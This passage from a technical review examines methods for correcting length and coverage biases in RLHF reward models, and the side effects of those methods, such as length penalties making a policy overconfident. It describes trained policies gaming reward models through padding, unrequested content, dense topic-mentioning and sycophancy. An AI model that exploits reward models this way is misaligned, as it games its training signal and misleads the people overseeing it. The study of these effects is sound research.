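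A rubric that gives 90% of its weight to the presence of listed items explicitly favors coverage. People who label preference pairs for a learned reward model, however, can mark an answer down for needless material even without a written criterion against it. In tests by Fein and colleagues, some recent reward models gave verbose math solutions lower scores. Training on such a model might make a policy's math solutions shorter, so the large increases in length with rubric rewards do not show what effect it would have.

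Experiments that trained policies on overall judgments had conflicting results. Ryu and colleagues trained one policy on a grader's preference between its answer and the original model's, which is closer to how a reward model learns. The answers averaged 3,584 characters and won 65.4% of comparisons with the original model. But the grader was told to consider necessity and correctness, which ordinary preference labels may not reflect. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, a grader read the whole checklist and gave a single score from 1 to 10. Appropriateness improved to 36.7, but the answers still averaged 10,700 characters, only about 9% less than with the ordinary rubric reward. So replacing many separate scores with one overall score is not enough to stop a policy from adding content.

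## Attempts to correct the preference, and their side effects

Attempts to remove a bias from a reward model can also show what the bias consists of. If a model stops scoring fuller answers higher once a correction cancels the effect of length, it was mostly rewarding length, but if it continues, something in the content must be raising the score. This reasoning works only if the correction changes nothing besides the effect of length, and some length corrections also change how the model scores content.

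### Removing a length direction

Fein and colleagues corrected reward models without retraining them. Before a reward model produces a score, it represents the whole answer as a vector $h$, a long list of numbers. The researchers averaged these vectors over verbose correct math solutions, subtracted the average for the concise versions, and scaled the result to a length of 1. This gave them a direction $p$ that roughly represents verbosity. They then removed each answer's component in that direction:

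$$h_{\text{new}} = h - (p \cdot h)\,p$$

If the score is a linear function of the vector with weights $w$, as it usually is, the edit has a simple effect:

$$r_{\text{new}} = r - (p \cdot h)(w \cdot p)$$

Here $p \cdot h$ measures how verbose the answer is, and $w \cdot p$ measures how strongly the model rewards verbosity. If $w \cdot p$ is 0.5, a verbose answer with $p \cdot h = 3$ loses 1.5 points, and a concise one with $p \cdot h = 1$ loses 0.5. If the model penalizes verbosity, $w \cdot p$ is negative, so the verbose answer gains points.

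The results fit this pattern. For DeBERTa, the old model that favored long answers, the rank correlation between length and score on RewardBench 2 fell from 0.611 to 0.067. For Skywork-Llama-8B, which had scored verbose math solutions too low, the correlation rose slightly, from 0.267 to 0.305. Average accuracy on the benchmark fell slightly, from 70.1% to 69.3%. When the reward models picked the best of 64 answers to a math problem, the edit reduced the average size of the correlation within prompts from 0.076 to 0.007 and raised the share of correct choices from 62.1% to 62.8%.

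This correction was aimed at length, but it also acts on content, because the verbose solutions added explanation as well as words and the direction $p$ mixes the two. DeBERTa's lower correlation therefore doesn't show whether the model had been rewarding length or added explanation. The mixture also seems to depend on the examples. For a similar test on general instructions, Fein and colleagues computed a new direction from AlpacaEval answers instead of reusing the one from math. A direction computed by comparing padded answers with equally long answers that contain extra facts would come closer to isolating coverage.

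Removing such a direction might still do harm, because many requests call for broad answers. Fein and colleagues could not make reward models less sycophantic toward users who were wrong without side effects, such as less agreement with users who were right. An edit that lowered the score of every broad answer could similarly penalize a good list of things to check before buying a used car.

Two other methods correct for length along with other features of style. *BiasReducer* makes a similar edit to the weights $w$, but for several attributes, and chooses which edits to apply to each new dataset. Across five reward models, it raised average accuracy on the hard comparisons in *RM-Bench* from 52.5% to 60.8%. In those comparisons, the wrong answer has more detail or formatting, so penalizing both would raise accuracy even if the penalty went too far. *DynaCF* instead gives a training pair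 less weight if small changes to the chosen answer's style or wordiness greatly change the score gap. For a model with 4 billion parameters, accuracy rose from 41.3% to 50.0% on the hard comparisons and stayed at about 91% on the easy ones, where the right answer has more detail or formatting. The steady accuracy on the easy comparisons is reassuring, since an excessive correction would probably have lowered it.

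### When people prefer the longer answer

Bu, Huo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Excess and Deficiency*, tested what happens when a correction suppresses length on every prompt. They compared two earlier methods with one of their own. The first earlier method balances the training data by length. The second, ODIN, trains separate scores for quality and length and then uses only the quality score. The new method also trains both scores, but it adds the length score back with a weight $g$ that depends on the prompt $x$:

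$$r(x, y) = r_{\text{quality}}(x, y) + g(x)\, r_{\text{length}}(x, y)$$

Training penalizes any correlation between the quality score and length, while the length score is trained to follow length closely. A third component learns $g$ from the prompt alone. $g$ could be high for a request such as "explain to me like I'm five" and close to zero for a narrow factual question.

The table gives results for reward models trained on WebGPT. An error means that the reward model scored the rejected answer higher.

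| Training method | Overall accuracy | Errors where people preferred the longer answer | Errors on other pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 62.2% | 19.5% | 64.2% |
| Data balanced by length | 59.1% | 44.3% | 37.2% |
| ODIN | 57.9% | 45.1% | 39.1% |
| Prompt-dependent weight | 63.2% | 30.5% | 46.6% |

The two uniform corrections lowered overall accuracy. Length carried some information about what people wanted, and the corrections lost more accuracy by ignoring it than they gained elsewhere. They also more than doubled the error rate on pairs where people preferred the longer answer, but this is weaker evidence that they discarded useful information. A model that always picks the longer answer makes no errors on those pairs, whatever people's reasons for choosing it, so any reduction in length bias will produce some.

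That information could be useful content or the annotators' own taste for long answers. Bu and colleagues also trained policies on the corrected reward models and used GPT-4o to compare them with an ordinarily trained policy. On prompts where people had preferred the longer answer, the ODIN policy won 26% of comparisons and lost 40%. On the other prompts, it won 30% and lost 22%. This suggests that the ODIN policy's shorter answers left out material that some requests needed, though GPT-4o may favor longer answers. The policy trained with the prompt-dependent weight won more often than it lost on both kinds of prompt.

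All of these methods act on length. A similar design could score coverage separately and learn from the prompt how much weight to give that score, but training it would require a reliable way to count distinct points.

### Training pairs that change length or content

*Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF through a Causal Lens* (Kim, Oh and Lee, 2025) varies length and content separately, using two kinds of edited answers. The first kind keeps the meaning but changes the length, for example by adding or deleting filler. The second keeps the length roughly the same but makes the content worse, for example by removing details or substituting other information.

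Kim and colleagues also used the first kind to diagnose a reference reward model. They started with 49,861 pairs in which the preferred answer was longer and checked whether the model changed its choice after edits intended to change only the length. In 47.4% of the pairs, it did so in more than half of the comparisons. If the edits preserved meaning, length determined many of the model's choices. The researchers used a classifier to catch edits that altered the meaning, but more than 99% of the edits passed, so either nearly all of them preserved meaning or the classifier missed some that didn't.

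For training, Kim and colleagues took pairs in which the choice had changed and marked the answer that won at equal length as better. They also taught the reward model to prefer original answers to equally long versions with worse content. The resulting policy wrote answers about 45% shorter than a policy trained on the uncorrected reward model, and it won more often against Llama-2-7B-chat, another language model (32.6% versus 28.5%). A policy trained with ODIN wrote answers of similar length but won only 11.3% of the time, which suggests that training on content mattered.

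The correction removed the reward model's strong preference for length, but two tests provide no sign that the model had become good at recognizing better content. On pairs from Chatbot Arena in which people preferred a much shorter answer, accuracy rose from 24.9% to 49.3%, about what guessing would give. On RewardBench, the corrected model's accuracy was 50.6%, also about chance.

The second kind of pair, in which an edit removes details without shortening the answer, could even strengthen a coverage bias. The original has more details per word, and the training data label it as better. That label is right if the details were useful, but if they were true and unnecessary, the reward model learns to favor denser answers whether or not the request called for the extra material.

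### Marking inflated answers as worse

A more direct way to correct a preference for content is to train the reward model on examples where the answer with that content is still the worse one. Bharadwaj and colleagues took pairs from the Skywork training data in which neither answer had a certain feature, such as vagueness. They had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected answer to add the feature, while the original chosen answer remained the better one. They then fine-tuned the reward models on these pairs and some ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena. The edits for vagueness change content, those for length change both length and content, and the others change tone, wording or format.

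Average miscalibration, the rate of disagreement with most human raters, fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap between how often reward models and people preferred the version with more of a feature fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Results differed widely between features.

| Feature | Change in miscalibration, in points |
|---|---|
| Vagueness | −22.8 |
| Jargon | −17.1 |
| Length | −3.4 |
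| Sycophancy | +3.8 |
| Structure | +4.7 |

The bias toward vague answers, the closest of these to a preference for coverage, improved the most. New examples could therefore remove much of these reward models' preference for breadth over depth. The bias toward length improved far less, which suggests that the two preferences are at least partly separate.

After the correction, the reward models disagreed with people more about structure and sycophancy. Bharadwaj and colleagues attribute this to overcorrection, since the reward models had not favored either feature more than people did. Overcorrection is likely because the added feature appears only in the worse answer of each training pair, so the reward model can learn to penalize the feature itself. A correction for coverage would carry the same risk if unrequested sections appeared only in bad answers. Adding pairs in which the fuller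 answer is better because the request calls for it might prevent this.

Some of the improvement might also come from training on more data of any kind. To test this, He and colleagues rewrote rejected answers using the six suspect mechanisms from RewardExplainer, including scope broadening and verbosity padding, and retrained three reward models with the results. They trained a control version of each model on the same amount of general preference data instead. The table gives accuracy on two benchmarks that test whether superficial features mislead a scorer.

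| Reward model | Benchmark | Original | General data | Targeted data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FsfairX-LLaMA3 | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 74.8% | 77.8% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 62.6% | 65.1% | 70.4% |
| RM-Mistral-7B | RewardHackBench | 70.2% | 76.2% | 78.7% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 69.0% | 70.1% | 74.5% |
| Skywork-V2-Qwen3-1.7B | RewardHackBench | 76.9% | 77.6% | 78.0% |
| | JudgeBiasBench | 75.8% | 76.4% | 76.6% |

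Targeted data did better than general data in every comparison, but general data alone accounted for 60% to 71% of the improvement on RewardHackBench. A study without a general-data control could therefore overstate the effect of its targeted examples. Targeting helped the newest reward model least, adding at most 0.4 points over general data.

This correction acts on both length and content, because some edits restate the answer and others broaden it. He et al. trained on all the mechanisms together and don't report a separate result for scope broadening. RewardHackBench's category for off-topic answers may be the closest to unrequested content. In that category, RM-Mistral-7B improved from 47.4% to 69.5% with general data and to 74.3% with targeted data, so most of that gain also came without targeted data.

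### Correcting both answers before judging

Zou and colleagues tried to reduce the tendency of vision-language judges to favor a more informative answer even when it is wrong (informativeness bias). Their method, BIRCH, needs no training. The judge first corrects both answers against the image and merges them into a reference text, or anchor, that keeps every detail it considers accurate. It then compares the original answers with the anchor.

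With the anchor, the bias fell by up to 17% across the tested judges, but much of it remained. For GPT-4o on the MLLM-as-a-Judge benchmark, it fell from 59.0 to 44.8 points. Its accuracy rose from 26.3% to 45.3% on pairs where people preferred the less informative answer, and from 85.3% to 90.1% on the rest. The judge had identified many of the errors when asked about the image directly, so part of its bias came from not checking the claims in the answers.

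In a simpler version, GPT-4o answered the question itself and used its own answer as the reference. This reduced its bias to 48.9 points, but also lowered its accuracy from 85.3% to 80.7% on pairs where people preferred the more informative answer. In one case, a judge rejected an answer for correctly describing the position of a sign, because the reference didn't mention the sign. The anchor avoids this problem by including accurate details from both answers.

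For the same reason, the anchor does little to reduce coverage bias. If one answer adds something true but unnecessary, the anchor includes it, so the answer without it matches the anchor less closely. The method could therefore strengthen a preference for unnecessary additions, though Zou and colleagues did not test this.

### A length penalty that made answers overconfident

The clearest example of a side effect comes from a training experiment by Lamparth and colleagues. They used GRPO to train Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small language model, on rewards from Skywork-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, and subtracted a penalty for every token:

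$$\text{reward} = r(x, y) - \lambda \cdot \frac{\text{tokens}}{100}$$

The experiment used four training runs at each $\lambda$ value (0, 4 and 8). At $\lambda = 8$, an answer with 34 fewer tokens gains 2.7 points. This is a strong length penalty, because under the Bradley-Terry model a 2.7-point gap means a 94% chance that the higher-scoring answer is better.

The table compares training without a penalty and with the strongest one.

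| Measure | No penalty | Strongest penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Average length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Average stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right from wrong answers | 0.72 | 0.65 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA (open factual questions) | 56% | 41% |
| Accuracy on MMLU (multiple-choice questions) | Unchanged | Unchanged |

The third row gives the probability that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence is uninformative. The penalty shortened answers as intended, but the model also became more confident and got more open questions wrong. Training without the penalty left confidence and accuracy at their original levels, so the penalty caused the change. Checking only length and multiple-choice accuracy would not have revealed these side effects.

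Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution, meaning that correcting one bias shifts training pressure to a related one. They attribute it to the length penalty, which discourages hedging, and to reward models' existing tendency to favor confident answers. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models preferred a plain wrong answer to the same wrong answer introduced with "I'm not entirely sure". Under a length penalty, a hedge therefore lowers the reward twice, once for expressing doubt and once for adding words, so training favors removing it.

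This explains the higher confidence better than the large drop in accuracy. Shorter answers may also give a small model less text in which to work out a fact before stating it, and a strong penalty may damage the model's answers. Training another policy to write equally short answers, with a reward that doesn't favor confidence, would help separate these explanations.

Sycophancy may also be linked to length. Lamparth and colleagues examined 14,375 answers that eight language models gave to people whom Reddit users had judged to be at fault in a dispute. Answers that took the person's side were about 125 characters shorter than the others, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore favor sycophantic answers, but sycophancy did not change significantly in the training experiment.

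### Why tests on fixed answers cannot certify a correction

Most benchmarks test a reward model on existing answers. During training, however, the policy writes new answers and moves toward whatever the corrected reward model scores highest. Those answers may have features that are rare in the benchmark, so the benchmark can completely miss a bias that the correction introduced.

Suppose a correction removes all reward for length but leaves the 0.2-point bonus for an unrequested feature from the earlier example, with the same KL penalty of 0.04. A policy that starts with the feature in 10% of its programs ends up including it in 94%, while one that starts with it in 0.001% ends up including it in 0.15%. The reward model's benchmark result is the same in both cases because the benchmark contains no information about either policy.

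Lamparth and colleagues prove a more general version of this. They construct four cases with the same reward model, the same correction and the same benchmark answers, and vary only the policy at the start of training. Every measurement on the benchmark gives the same result in all four cases, yet the policies end up in different cells of the table below. Knowing the true quality of every benchmark answer would not help distinguish the cases, because they differ in answers that the benchmark doesn't contain.

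| Quality of the trained policy's answers | No other unwanted feature changes | Another unwanted feature changes |
|---|---|---|
| Improves | Successful correction | Improvement with a side effect |
| Stays the same | No real effect | Bias substitution |
| Gets worse | Overcorrection | Harmful bias substitution |

In 2025, Huang and colleagues proposed estimating the part of the score associated with each answer length and subtracting it. Lamparth and colleagues tested this correction on five reward models. With all AlpacaEval prompts pooled, the average size of the correlation between length and score fell from 0.316 to 0.037. Within prompts, however, all four newer models favored shorter answers after the correction, and three of them had a stronger length preference than before. On GSM8K, all five models favored longer answers after the correction, and one model's accuracy in picking the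 best answer fell by 3.6 points. The correction looked successful in the pooled test because it was designed to reduce the pooled correlation.

To distinguish the outcomes in the table, researchers have to compare policy outputs from before and after the correction, checking their quality and whether they have other unwanted features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend using at least two starting policies and tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy. They also recommend reporting the overall scale of the scores. A correction that halves every score gap leaves all rankings unchanged but has the same effect on training as doubling the KL penalty.

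Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting biases in reward models, and none reported enough to rule out that the correction had replaced one bias with another. In five, quality fell in at least one setting, including two that Lamparth and colleagues retested. Another twelve measured an improvement in policies' answers but did not report how the other unwanted features changed. The remaining thirteen did not measure the quality of the policies' answers. The corrections may still have worked, but the published results are not enough to confirm it.

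*BiasReducer* provides part of the missing evidence. It used Claude Sonnet 5 to rate the quality, unnecessary verbosity and sycophancy of answers from policies trained on a corrected reward model. Verbosity and sycophancy fell, while quality stayed about the same. The ratings did not cover confidence, so they could have missed the substitution that Lamparth and colleagues found.

### From length to dense coverage

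A length penalty could also push a policy toward covering more topics in fewer words. Suppose a reward model adds 0.6 points for each extra topic, however briefly the answer covers it, and the length penalty is 4 points per 100 tokens. Adding a topic then raises the net score if it takes fewer than 15 tokens.

| Addition | Reward for the topic | Length penalty | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| A paragraph of 60 tokens | +0.6 | −2.4 | −1.8 |
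| A mention of 10 tokens | +0.6 | −0.4 | +0.2 |

If a long paragraph and a brief mention of another topic would raise the reward equally without a length penalty, adding the penalty gives the policy a reason to drop the paragraph and keep the mention. Its answers could become shorter while touching on more topics, and someone checking only average length would conclude that the problem was gone. In code, the policy might similarly add compact optional settings, such as `newest_first`, instead of long comments.

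A length penalty could also have the opposite effect. Most points take more than a few words to make, so a strong enough penalty would remove useful additions as well as needless ones. Which effect is larger depends on how much a reward model rewards merely mentioning a point, which probably varies between models.

Nobody appears to have measured this. Coverage is not one of the three features that Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking, and their experiment did not count the points in each answer. Kim and colleagues describe their policy's shorter answers as rich in content, which would be consistent with denser coverage, but they measured only length and win rates. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* offers an indirect hint, since halving the maximum length in its rubric experiments hardly made answers more appropriate.

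Of the corrections tested so far, the vagueness pairs from Bharadwaj and colleagues come closest to addressing dense coverage, because they penalize breadth without depth while keeping length roughly equal. But the researchers tested only the reward models and did not train a policy on the corrected scores. To test directly whether a length penalty also corrects the coverage bias, researchers could train policies from the same starting model with and without the penalty, on requests that a plain answer fully satisfies, and have people count the requested and unrequested points in each answer. If the penalty reduced the number of words but not the number of unrequested points, it would have corrected only the length bias.
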